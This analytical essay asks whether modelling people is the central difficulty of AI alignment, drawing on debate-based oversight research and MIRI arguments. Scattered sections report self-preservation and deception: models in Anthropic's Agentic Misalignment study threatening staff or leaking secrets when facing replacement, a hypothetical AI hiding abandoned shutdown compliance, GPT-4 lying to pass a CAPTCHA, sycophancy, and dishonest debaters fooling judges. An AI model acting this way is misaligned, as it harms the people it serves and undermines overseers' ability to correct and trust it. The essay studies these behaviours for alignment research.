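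Meehl also described a problem with testing psychological theories, first in 1967 and again in later work. According to Meehl (1990), strong theories in physics predict a number, so a more precise experiment is more likely to expose a false theory. Theories in soft psychology often predict only that one group will score higher than another. Suppose a theory predicts that members who hear the challenger speak become more likely to reject the offer. With a large enough sample, a researcher will detect some difference, however small, and the theory passes if that difference happens to be in the predicted direction, so a better experiment makes the test easier to pass. *What ails the social sciences*, published in Works in Progress, cites a review of ten years of psychology articles in which only 24 per cent of the articles mentioned a specific theory, and those articles mentioned 359 different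 theories in total.

Some of the difficulty may come from rules rather than from people. *Are the social sciences challenging because of fundamental difficulties or because of imposed ones?*, a post its writer describes as speculation, argues that privacy, research ethics and fear of misuse hold social scientists back. Psychologists can't inspect people the way engineers can inspect every log of a failing website. The writer guesses that removing all privacy concerns would increase fundamental discoveries by 20 to 1,000 per cent. The Dutch study gives some reason to doubt the higher figures, because detailed records on a whole population didn't predict births very well. But those records left out medical treatment and everything people had said in private, and an AI assistant that members confide in would have some of that missing information.

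### The mathematics of autumn 2026

All this concerns what human researchers find hard, and AI systems might find different things hard. Premise 3 would be better supported if AI systems were worse at modelling people than at mathematics, and in some ways they are.

*The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026), describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as the best way to divide a network, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless a very large class of apparently intractable problems also has fast solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

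Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company said in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had found the proof on 18 October, and that a day later they had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

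AI systems have also taken over some of the checking. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents produced it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Checking a proof this long by rule had always been possible in principle, but it had been too much work.

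Herrmann and colleagues' warning applies here, since companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the models' failures. But mathematicians had posed these conjectures years or decades earlier and had tried hard to prove them, so OpenAI did not make up easy problems to suit its models.

The same models were less impressive at ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, mostly research on AI, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 did 17 points better, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking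 out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This suggests an alternative to premise 3. Mathematics may be easier for AI than modelling people because a computer can check mathematical answers but can't check the answers to much of what we ask about people.

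### People or checkability

Checkability is likely to matter because a developer can let a model attempt a proof thousands of times and reward it whenever a proof checker accepts one. The model can also use the checker as it works, discarding failed attempts until one passes. Neither is possible when an expert has to read and judge each report.

To separate the two explanations, we need tasks that are about people but checkable, and tasks that are open-ended but not about people.

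| Task | About people? | Can a rule check the answer? | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Unique Games Conjecture | No | Yes, at once | Proved it |
| Estimating how people rate everyday behaviour | Yes | Yes, against a survey | Closer to the average than any individual rater |
| Predicting births | Yes | Yes, after three years | Moderately well |
| Epoch's research work | Mostly not | No | Below the standard for staff |

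The second and fourth rows count against the idea that the subject of people is the obstacle. But the births result shows that checkable answers aren't enough, because the language model did no better than decision trees even though the question was exact and a rule could score every answer.

Unlike the births, the proof can be worked out from the information in the problem. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needs only the conjecture's statement and the rules of mathematics, so a system that thinks for long enough can find one without learning anything new about the world. However long it thinks, it can't work out from a woman's 2020 records whom she met in 2021. Nor can it work out which way a balanced rock will fall if nobody has measured which way it leans. Missing information and slow checks can therefore make physics hard for AI too, and they explain the pattern in the table better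 than whether a problem involves people.

These comparisons are rough, because the four studies used different models and different standards of success. Epoch's tasks, in the last row, weren't about people, but a defender of premise 3 could fairly reply that the models may have missed the important findings because they didn't see what a reader would want to know. When no rule can check a piece of work, somebody usually has to judge it, and a system that modelled that person better would probably do better work. So open-ended tasks may often depend on modelling people, even when the tasks are about computers.

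This reply saves part of premise 3 but changes its claim. The revised claim is that people are hard to model because they set standards that they can't fully state. That is a problem for an assistant drafting a report for the executive, and a larger one for an assistant that has to do what the union wants. The revised premise no longer depends on a union being harder to predict than a physical system, which is true of eclipses but not of turbulence.

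The union could try to make its question checkable by scoring the assistant on how well it predicts ballots, and the assistant would probably improve over many ballots. But it could predict every ballot correctly and still leave members worse off. Scoring it on members' satisfaction would again give it an incentive to lower their expectations. Either score would be easy to check, but somebody would first have to decide that it was close enough to what the union wants, and no rule can check that decision.

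## Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even if the union's assistant knew what the members want, which of their choices are mistakes and how they will vote next month, its makers would still have to get it to act on that knowledge. Premise 4 is that this remaining work is easier than the modelling, or depends on it. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study alignment, thinks that this work is where most of the difficulty lies.

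### Aiming an AI at anything

Soares thinks working out how to aim a general AI at any chosen goal is harder than working out which goal to choose, because experience affects abilities and goals differently. A system that is trained on many tasks keeps learning the same lessons about accurate thinking, because all the tasks involve the same world. Similarly, people who count apples, votes and coins all end up with the same arithmetic. If the assistant is wrong about turnout, the ballot will reveal the error, and correcting it will help the assistant predict other things.

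An assistant that wants members to prosper needs much the same skills as one that wants high satisfaction scores, and both can forecast the ballot perfectly. Facts about the world can correct an assistant's false beliefs, but wanting high scores isn't a false belief, so no fact will show the assistant that it is wrong. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter" and sees no reason why becoming more capable would give an assistant the goal we want.

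Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough while they lived as apes do. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of starting to want as many descendants as possible. Soares expects something similar when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Its developers might have taught it to let them switch it off. But most goals are easier to reach if the system stays on, so one that plans well has a reason to abandon the habit, and perhaps to hide that it has.

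He illustrates the difficulty with a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this precisely would take a very capable AI. If it makes the strawberries and then stops, its makers have managed both to direct it to a chosen task and to limit what else it does.

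The problem is a good test of premise 4 because the AI hardly needs to know what anyone values. If the problem would still be very hard, then much of the difficulty of alignment has little to do with modelling people. But one part of the problem does involve modelling people, because an AI that makes strawberries will also warm the room and use electricity, and somebody has to judge which side effects count as doing something else. Soares allows for this when he says that a system might pass by being very well aligned with people's intuitive idea of inaction.

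He isn't reassured when an AI answers moral questions correctly. He imagines a company whose AI learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as it answers anything else, but stops behaving well when its abilities suddenly increase. He said in advance that he wouldn't treat such answers as much evidence either way. He also admits that, inconveniently for his view, we have already seen most of the warning signs he expects. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability and still behaved well, though he can't specify those thresholds.

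Both theories predict that a system that has read a great deal about morality will give good answers, so it is fair to discount those answers as evidence. But Soares's theory then needs other support, and evolution is a single case in which nobody was checking the results. Developers can test an AI and retrain it if they dislike what they find. AI systems have also become able to prove theorems that defeated specialists for decades, and they still mostly do what their users ask. Soares could reply that they can't yet act in the world well enough for the turn he predicts to have come. That may be true, but his theory becomes less likely the longer AI systems keep behaving well as their abilities grow.

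Soares still thinks people could solve alignment, which he describes as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but we can look into our own minds more directly than into physical fields. Alignment is unusual because researchers probably have to master it before they have had much practice with general AI. He thinks people with such systems would be likely to kill themselves by accident within a few years. He is pessimistic mainly because so few people work on the parts he considers central.

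He also treats the choice of goal as more of a technical matter than a moral one. We could specify a process for finding out what people value instead of writing down what is good, but he would postpone even that and give the first powerful systems limited goals that end the period of greatest danger. But anything an AI did to end a worldwide danger would affect every government, and people would disagree about it, as union members disagree about a strike. The developers would therefore face questions about what groups want much sooner than he suggests.

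### Barnett's challenge to the older fears

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) tells a story to show why goals are hard to state. A man in a wheelchair wants to get his mother out of a burning building, and he has a device that brings about any outcome he can specify. He specifies that she should be as far as possible from its centre, and a gas explosion throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every new condition leaves out something else he cares about, such as her health or her state of mind. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

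By 2023 GPT-4 could give sensible advice on how to get someone out of a burning building, and some people concluded that the older fears had been mistaken. Barnett (2023) made a more careful case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He distinguishes understanding human values from value identification, which means having an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or say nothing. Getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly is a further problem.

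Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected understanding to be hard. He says they expected both value identification and the further problem to be hard. In 2016, for instance, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett says GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving value identification, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer.

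Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the wish story was about how much information a goal has to contain. He argued that getting anything into an AI's goals is difficult and unreliable, especially if it is complicated, while getting the same thing into its predictions is far easier but does nothing to solve the main problem. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In May 2024 he added a note to the story, saying that people were misrepresenting it and that its example wasn't about an AI.

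Rob Bensinger, a colleague of both men at MIRI, said that the broom example was meant to show that nobody could write a formal description of a system that fills a cauldron and reliably does nothing drastic along the way. It was not a forecast. MIRI hoped that somebody would find this annoying and work out a solution. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, recalled that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care.

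Both sides are partly right about the texts. The device in the wish story doesn't understand anything, so the story can't be about a failure of understanding. But in his talk, Soares gave the broom's incomplete objective as the first difficulty, so MIRI did present specifying a goal as hard in its own right. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early.

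Yudkowsky thinks that understanding people was always going to be the easy part for a sufficiently capable AI, and Barnett thinks that putting people's values into a usable form has turned out easier than MIRI feared. Whichever of them remembers correctly, both views are hard to reconcile with the idea that modelling people is the hardest part of alignment. However, they were mostly discussing the judgments of ordinary individuals, and an AI's good sense about burning buildings is little evidence that it can work out what a divided union wants.

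### What a model's good judgment is worth

One commenter on Barnett's post summarized his position as saying that programmers no longer need to write out human morality, because a line of code can call GPT-4 and ask it what is good. Another replied that a line of code can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up, which nobody considers a solution to alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger would know nothing about the decision and would be far too slow, while a language model inside the system could have the same information as the rest of the system. But even well-informed advice is useful only if the system follows it.

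A further reply explains why better understanding might not improve an AI's goals. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the behaviour developers reward. If the AI already has a detailed picture of the world, specifying a goal takes only *L* extra bits of information, and the chance of getting that goal is roughly

$$P(\text{goal})\ \propto\ 2^{-L(\text{goal}\,\mid\,\text{picture of the world})}$$

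Suppose the goal "serve the members" takes 30 bits to describe, and another goal takes 20 and leads to equally good behaviour in training, perhaps because the AI predicts that behaving well for now will help it later. The other goal is then 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a better understanding of the world shortens each description by ten bits, to 20 and 10, the ratio stays the same. Better understanding helps only if it shortens the descriptions of good goals by more than those of other goals.

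These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones. Language models may be a favourable case, though, because they learn from what people write. They have to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early, and *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes human-like motivations more likely. Bensinger's older writing assumed the opposite order, in which programmers would give a goal to a simple early system that couldn't yet understand what they meant, and the system would keep the faulty goal once it could.

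A year after his post, Barnett restated its main idea in terms of how models behave. People give language models instructions in English, and the models usually carry them out as the user meant, without taking the literal wording to a harmful extreme. Soares can't dismiss this as mere understanding, because it concerns what the models do. But the evidence comes mostly from ordinary requests, where doing the right thing involves no trade-off for the model.

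### Models that do what they call harmful

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested harder cases by giving 16 models from several companies office jobs in simulated firms. In some runs the firm planned to replace the model, and in others the firm's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every company sometimes chose to harm the firm or its staff, for example by threatening someone or passing on secrets. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical, then went ahead. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour less common but didn't stop it.

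The scenarios left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and all the people in them were fictional, which some models may have detected. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it stated it was a test.

A model that is working on a task may fail to apply a judgment it would give if asked, much as several models knew that Mary hadn't seen the mould on her crisps and still predicted that she would report it. It may also give finishing the task more weight than avoiding the harm. Or its answers to moral questions and its conduct during long tasks may be separate behaviours that training never connected. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Reminders improved the predictions about Mary, but here even explicit instructions only made the harmful conduct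 less common. This suggests that overlooking the harm wasn't the only cause, and the models that described their own conduct as unethical can't have overlooked it.

People also act against values they can state. Someone may say in a survey that speeding is wrong and then speed on the way home. So these failures aren't unique to AI, and they fall well short of the general collapse Soares predicts.

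Anthropic's study counts against the idea that good conduct follows from good understanding, because some of the models in it seem to have understood enough and still behaved badly. The rest of alignment may well depend on modelling people, though, as premise 4 allows.

### A skill that serves any goal

Modelling people is useful whatever one wants from them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) follows the philosopher Paul Grice in describing the layers of thought that communication needs. When the general secretary tells a member something, she intends him to recognise that she intends him to respond. Deception also needs thoughts about thoughts, since a deceiver intends someone to have a false belief. Ward mentions a dog that scratched at the door and, when its owner got up to let it out, jumped into his chair. If the dog planned this, it used the same understanding it would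 need to ask honestly to be let out.

Street describes the consequences for AI assistants. Someone who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how tax works, and a system that can tell which they want will serve them better. But the same system might misread a user's complaint about a manager as a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter.

Other problems arise when the inference is correct. A voter may want to support the best candidate but dislike having her prejudices challenged. An assistant that infers both has to choose between helping her and pleasing her, and Street warns that training on people's ratings may favour pleasing her. Some users want to hurt somebody, and an assistant that correctly infers this has a reason to refuse.

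Street also cites evidence that language models already treat people according to what they seem to know. In one study, models gave less accurate answers to users who appeared less able to judge the answers. In another test, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment to persuade a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. It isn't clear how much theory of mind this took. A model could have learned from its training text that such excuses work, without representing anyone's beliefs. Street calls for research on the role theory of mind plays in models' answers.

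This makes the order of research important. If modelling improves but control over goals doesn't, each improvement makes a system with the wrong goals more effective. Someone who accepts premise 4 would want better models of people as soon as possible, while someone persuaded by Soares might prefer them to come last. Developers can't easily delay these models, though, because a system has to learn a good deal about people to write well for them.

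### Training conduct

Anthropic has tried to make a model act on what it understands by training it on a constitution, a short list of legal and ethical principles. Street explains that the model judges how well its own answers follow the principles, and Anthropic uses those judgements to train it further. One principle asks for the answer that most "supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". No system could apply this without already knowing roughly what people mean by brotherhood. Street suggests that theory of mind could help a model interpret such abstract principles. If so, better modelling of people would directly improve the training. This is probably the best example of the rest of alignment depending on modelling people.

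The method also has limits. The model marks its own work, so if it misreads a principle, the mistake can affect both its answers and its marks. A model that gets good marks for its answers may still behave badly in long tasks where it acts on its own. Anthropic developed the method for its Claude models, one of which, Claude Opus 4, resorted to threats in the company's own experiment.

### Theory of mind and care

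Emmett Shear thinks training an AI to follow rules or instructions is the wrong aim. In his conversation with Séb Krier on The Cognitive Revolution, he says people's goals and values rest on something he calls care, which is how much different states of the world matter to them. A father who cares about his son pays attention to how the boy is doing before he has any particular goal for him. Shear thinks a child or an AI that only follows rules is dangerous.

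He wants an AI to have theory of mind as well as care. He says current agents are bad at working out what others want, seeing how others will interpret their behaviour, and foreseeing how their own goals might change. He illustrates the last with a pill that would turn you into a vampire who kills and tortures people and feels wonderful about it. You would refuse it, even though your future self would be delighted. A recommender like the one that made Bob a conspiracy theorist would give you the pill, because it would judge by the scores of the person you became.

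Softmax hopes to teach agents these skills in simulations where they cooperate, compete, and form and break up teams. He compares this to the way language models learn to write emails by first learning from every other kind of text.

Shear partly agrees with Soares about where the difficulty lies. He says we are much worse at what he calls technical alignment than at deciding what to ask for. But he counts inferring what a person means as part of technical alignment, so in his view theory of mind is one of the hard parts.

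Shear also thinks that a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous, and he illustrates this with the same story that Soares used. Soares blamed Mickey's trouble on what he left out of his instructions. Shear worries that a person whose power exceeds his wisdom could do great damage even if the broom did exactly what he meant. An AI that cared about people would sometimes refuse to obey.

Even then, Shear doesn't expect alignment to be finished. He says families stay together by "constantly re-knitting the fabric", and the programme's host, Nathan Labenz, sums up the aim for AI as ongoing negotiation. Krier agrees that nobody should try to settle values permanently, but he sees AI as a tool and looks to processes like those of liberal democracy to work out what it should be for.

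Shear guesses that an AI comes to care about whatever goes along with reward in its training, which brings back the problem that Soares raised. An agent that earns points through teamwork might come to care about its teammates or only about the points, and it could behave identically in the simulation either way. One critic of Softmax adds that its agents deal only with others of equal ability, and so don't learn how to treat someone much weaker. This matters for any plan based on negotiation. The union can negotiate with the employer because its members can strike, but people might have no comparable leverage over a very capable AI.

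### Minds that don't want approval

When people judge whether someone will treat them well, they draw on what they know of their own motives. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that this could badly mislead us about future AI. He thinks the human brain has a built-in drive, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to is pleased with us, even if they aren't present and we only imagine their reaction.

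Byrnes suggests that this drive lets someone saving for a car she will buy in three months enjoy the saving, because she is already proud of the plan. He also uses it to explain why most people follow rules when nobody is watching. Ordinary rewards wouldn't have that effect. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed a robot following the rules, he would expect the robot to learn to want you to notice, but not to take pride in following the rules.

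His account of the brain is partly conjecture, and he says researchers haven't worked out all the details. His conditional claim about AI is easier to accept: a system without such a drive would lack traits we take for granted in one another. For example, people who learn that their help is unwelcome usually try something else, and most don't mind their values changing somewhat as they get older. Byrnes expects an AI with long-range plans and no wish for approval to protect its present goals, because losing them would interfere with the plans. Such an AI would be poorly suited to Shear's re-knitting, which needs everyone involved to be willing to change. Ward raises the contrary possibility that a self-aware AI might change its goals after reflecting on them, which he thinks discussions of AI risk have neglected. Such changes could make the AI better or worse.

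It is uncertain how far the warning applies to current systems. Byrnes accepts that language models act to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, since they learn by imitating people. He takes no side on whether this would last in more powerful models, because he doesn't think language models can become general AI or go far beyond what people already know. The new proofs of autumn 2026 cast doubt on that limit. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, and Byrnes expects this training to produce ruthless behaviour unless someone builds in a drive like ours, which nobody yet knows how to do.

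Byrnes writes about intuitions in general, but his argument also applies to theory of mind. We learned to read minds by practising on people, nearly all of whom want others to think well of them. So if the assistant writes movingly about how ashamed it would be to mislead the members, we can't infer that it has anything like shame to restrain it, and even a researcher who understands people extremely well could make that mistake.

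Unions rely on people's wish for approval more than you would guess from their rulebooks. Byrnes argues that honest institutions survive because nearly everyone in them wants to keep to the rules and will go to some trouble to expose the few who don't. A union can trust its vote counters partly because most of them would be ashamed to lose a ballot paper. If AI agents counted the votes instead, the union would need a way to check the result that worked even if none of the agents cared what the members thought.

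## Whether modelling people is a separate research problem

If AI agents counted the union's votes, people would still have to check the count, or check the program that checked it. At some point an AI's makers depend on how well people judge its work, and this is where the separateness claim, that modelling people is a research problem of its own, is most plausible. If the claim is false, funders can pay for other alignment work and expect models of people to improve as a by-product. Four questions help to test it:

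- Would the problem remain if researchers solved the rest of alignment?
- Does it need methods that the rest of alignment doesn't use?
- Would it persist as AI became more capable, if nobody worked on it?
- Can researchers make progress on it now?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the problem deserves its own researchers. If only the last answer is no, the problem is still separate, but hiring people to work on it would achieve little for now.

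### Judging a debate

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. Suppose the union's assistant reads 900 pages of the employer's accounts and concludes that the employer can't afford a better offer. The executive could check this only by reading the accounts too.

In a method called debate, a second copy of the assistant argues that the employer can afford more. The copies take turns, and a member of the executive reads the exchange and picks a winner. If the first copy leaves out a reserve fund, the second can point to the page that mentions it, and the judge has to read one page instead of 900. Training rewards each copy only for winning, in the hope that honest arguments will win because a good opponent will expose a lie.

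A debate doesn't need to cover every argument. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), two AIs advise someone on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. If the first AI is a skilled debater, it will have raised its best objection, so the failure of that objection is evidence that its others would have failed too.

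Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that there is a threshold of judging ability. A judge above it can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, and ends up with more accurate views than she would have reached alone. If the judge is below it, training makes the debaters better at playing on her biases, because she rewards whichever one does so. They said this was an intuition and could be wrong, for instance because some questions might need much better judges than others. They also didn't know whether people were above the threshold.

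"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments to test whether the honest side wins a debate. AI systems in 2019 couldn't hold a real debate in ordinary language, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge. The experimenters would have to know the right answer to tell whether the honest side had won. The judge would have to not know it, but be able to check some of the facts. The experimenters would also have to remove signs of lying that an AI wouldn't show, such as a nervous tone of voice. And the debaters would need practice, since honesty might beat only inexperienced liars.

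In an early trial, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, with one of them lying. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew to mark parts of the picture and, at the end, a single pixel that each of them chose. The honest debater usually won, by narrowing the disagreement to a smaller and smaller area. But Irving and Askell were wary of the result because a judge could catch the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is hard for a person who is making them up but might be easy for an AI.

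A debate between experts in theoretical computer science went worse. A layperson who was present believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, which dealt with this problem. The honest expert had lost the first debate because they had a poor model of the judge. An honest AI debater would need a good one, although it would help a dishonest debater too.

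### What came of the proposal

In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years asking what social scientists could do about AI risk later objected that people read the paper's title too broadly. The critic said the paper described a job for researchers who had run large experiments on people, could program and knew some machine learning, which ruled out an economist who had never programmed, and estimated that there were at most two such openings a year.

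The number of openings reflects what laboratories were willing to pay for, which may differ from what alignment needs. The same writer's more relevant complaint was that these experiments copy an AI set-up as closely as possible and aren't really about how people work. They test a training method that includes a person, which is a small part of what most people would mean by modelling people.

The experiments did turn up serious problems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes OpenAI studies from 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by giving arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity.

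The hidden flaws were harder to deal with. If every step in an argument rests on ten others, there are a million steps six levels down, and a single wrong one could make the conclusion false. The honest debater may be sure there is a mistake and still be unable to find it. According to the AISI alignment team's agenda of May 2025, a dishonest debater can produce such an argument fairly quickly, but an honest one could take exponentially longer to refute it.

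A perfectly rational judge with limited time would face this difficulty too, so it has little to do with human psychology. Researchers found this mathematical problem by watching people play the AI's role. Computer scientists have since designed a new form of debate that avoids the problem under certain conditions, and AISI wants someone to test that form on people.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

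Asking more judges helps if their errors are random, but not if they all make the same mistake, such as misreading a pension clause. AISI calls systematic human error "a major problem" for debate, and an AI that knew which questions people tend to get wrong could steer debates towards them.

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treat the human judge as a function:

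$$H:X\to\Delta Y$$

Here *X* is the set of questions, and *ΔY* means the judge's answer to a given question can vary, with some probability for each possible answer. The debate procedure *M* can consult *H* whenever it needs a human judgement. The aim is for *M(H)*, the procedure with real people in it, to be safe even though *H* is sometimes wrong.

The AISI team assumes that people are wrong on some small fraction of questions, *ε*, without assuming which ones. The procedure then checks whether that many errors could reverse its conclusion, and reports uncertainty if so. As a simplified example, suppose the assistant's conclusion about the accounts rests on people's answers to 100 questions, of which at most two are wrong. The executive can rely on the conclusion if it would hold even if any two answers were reversed, but should treat the matter as open if it depends on a single answer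 about the reserve fund.

A commenter on the agenda doubted that anyone could define systematic error well enough for this, since every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of a person. The reply was that the method still makes a big assumption about people, but a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased. The method also needs a value for *ε*, which only experiments can supply. Mathematicians can prove what follows if people are wrong 2 per cent of the time, but not whether the actual rate is 2 per cent or 20.

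Existing experiments may give too hopeful a picture of oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a method that works this year could fail with next year's models even if the same people use it.

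*Can we trust the judge?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes studying judges with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from which answer she leans towards. The usual measure of the ability is

$$d'=z(\text{share of true claims accepted})-z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one judge accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, and another accepts 40 per cent and 10 per cent. Both have a *d′* of about 1.03, so they are equally good at telling true from false, but one is too trusting and the other too suspicious. Telling the first to be more sceptical would help her, while the same advice would make the second worse.

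Raters' errors can also teach an AI to flatter. If raters score an answer slightly higher when it agrees with them, training rewards agreement whether or not they are right. Irving and Askell warned in 2019 that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. Researchers with a better model of raters could correct for this bias. In April 2026 AISI reported that the way users phrase their input affects how much models flatter them, so part of the remedy may not require a model of the user.

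### Supervisors and the four questions

AISI has sketched a safety case for debate, meaning a structured argument that a system trained this way would be safe. The argument has to show that the AI has learned to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the AI will behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. If judges reliably preferred some kind of wrong answer, the game wouldn't reward correct answers, even if researchers had established everything else. So this problem would remain after the others were solved, at least for alignment methods that rely on human judgement.

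Modelling people also needs different methods, because nobody can prove how tired raters judge long answers. More capable AI won't solve the problem on its own. A stronger debater can find better arguments for the truth but also more persuasive ones for a falsehood, and Recchia and colleagues' result suggests that people become less able to judge models as the models improve. Language models have at least removed one obstacle, since they can now act as the debaters.

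Researchers already have plenty of questions to work on. AISI wants to know whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss an answer before scoring it, or give them longer to think. It also asks whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically, and what people should ask a more expert AI to find out if it is right. The Alignment Project, AISI's funding programme, awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million in 2025 and invites applications from cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists.

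The claim that modelling people is a separate research problem is well supported, then, in the case of supervisors. But how people judge an AI's work is a narrower subject than what they value. A researcher could learn exactly how executive members misread financial analysis without learning what any of them wants from a pay deal.

### Aligning societies and aligning machines

Irving and Askell left groups aside because they thought the problem was hard enough with one person. The alignment researcher Alex Flint has compared aligning groups with aligning AI. He defines alignment as changing whatever determines how an intelligent system behaves in the long run, so that the system serves what we value. A government does this to an economy by enforcing property rights, and a founder does it to a company by deciding what to reward. Governments, founders and AI developers all need a model of the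 system, a workable statement of the goal, a theory of how a change would affect behaviour, and the practical skill to make the change.

They also have similar problems. Any fixed statement of a goal leaves something out, and a system that pursues it hard enough will eventually depart from what people wanted. The system may also find options its designers overlooked, as when companies that are supposed to obey the rules of a market start lobbying to change them. People can often correct a government or company in time because it moves at roughly the speed of the people in it, but an AI might move too fast for them to correct.

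Flint considers several such differences and concludes that the main one is that AI researchers have to be more precise. Someone can design a good court without first working out what an agent is or reducing ethics to its simplest concepts, presumably because the judges and lawyers already share an understanding of these things. An engineer building a mind can't assume it will have that understanding. But language models pick up much of it from human writing, so they may need less spelled out than Flint's comparison suggests.

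Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks agency follows the same principles at every scale, from the competing motives within one person to companies and countries. On this view, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. In his profile for the MATS research programme, he says existing theories are poor at describing agents that model, threaten or merge with one another.

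He illustrates the problem with two people, Alice and Bob, who each simply want as much cake as possible. Standard theory says that if they combine into a single rational agent, it should maximise a weighted average of what they want. If Alice gets a share *a* of the cake and her weight is *w*, that average is

$$U=w\,a+(1-w)(1-a)$$

If *w* is more than a half, the best choice is to give Alice everything. If it is less, the best choice is to give Bob everything. If it is exactly a half, every division is equally good, and even a tiny bribe could decide which one is chosen. No weight makes the combined agent prefer an even split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would then have a reason to back out.

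Ngo instead proposes that Alice and Bob agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. A union's rulebook is a similar attempt to let members act together without first merging their wishes into one. Ngo presents the theory as a rough sketch, and it is too early to tell whether one set of principles covers both minds and countries. If it does, the theory of groups isn't separate from the theory of agents, and much of it will be mathematics.

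In a talk to effective altruists, he also argued that AI safety needs better sociopolitical thinking. People who worry about AI now influence laws and governments, where a well-meant mistake can do great harm. Blocking open-source models, for example, might slow research into how models work inside. This is a good reason for researchers to study politics, but it concerns their own understanding rather than an AI's behaviour.

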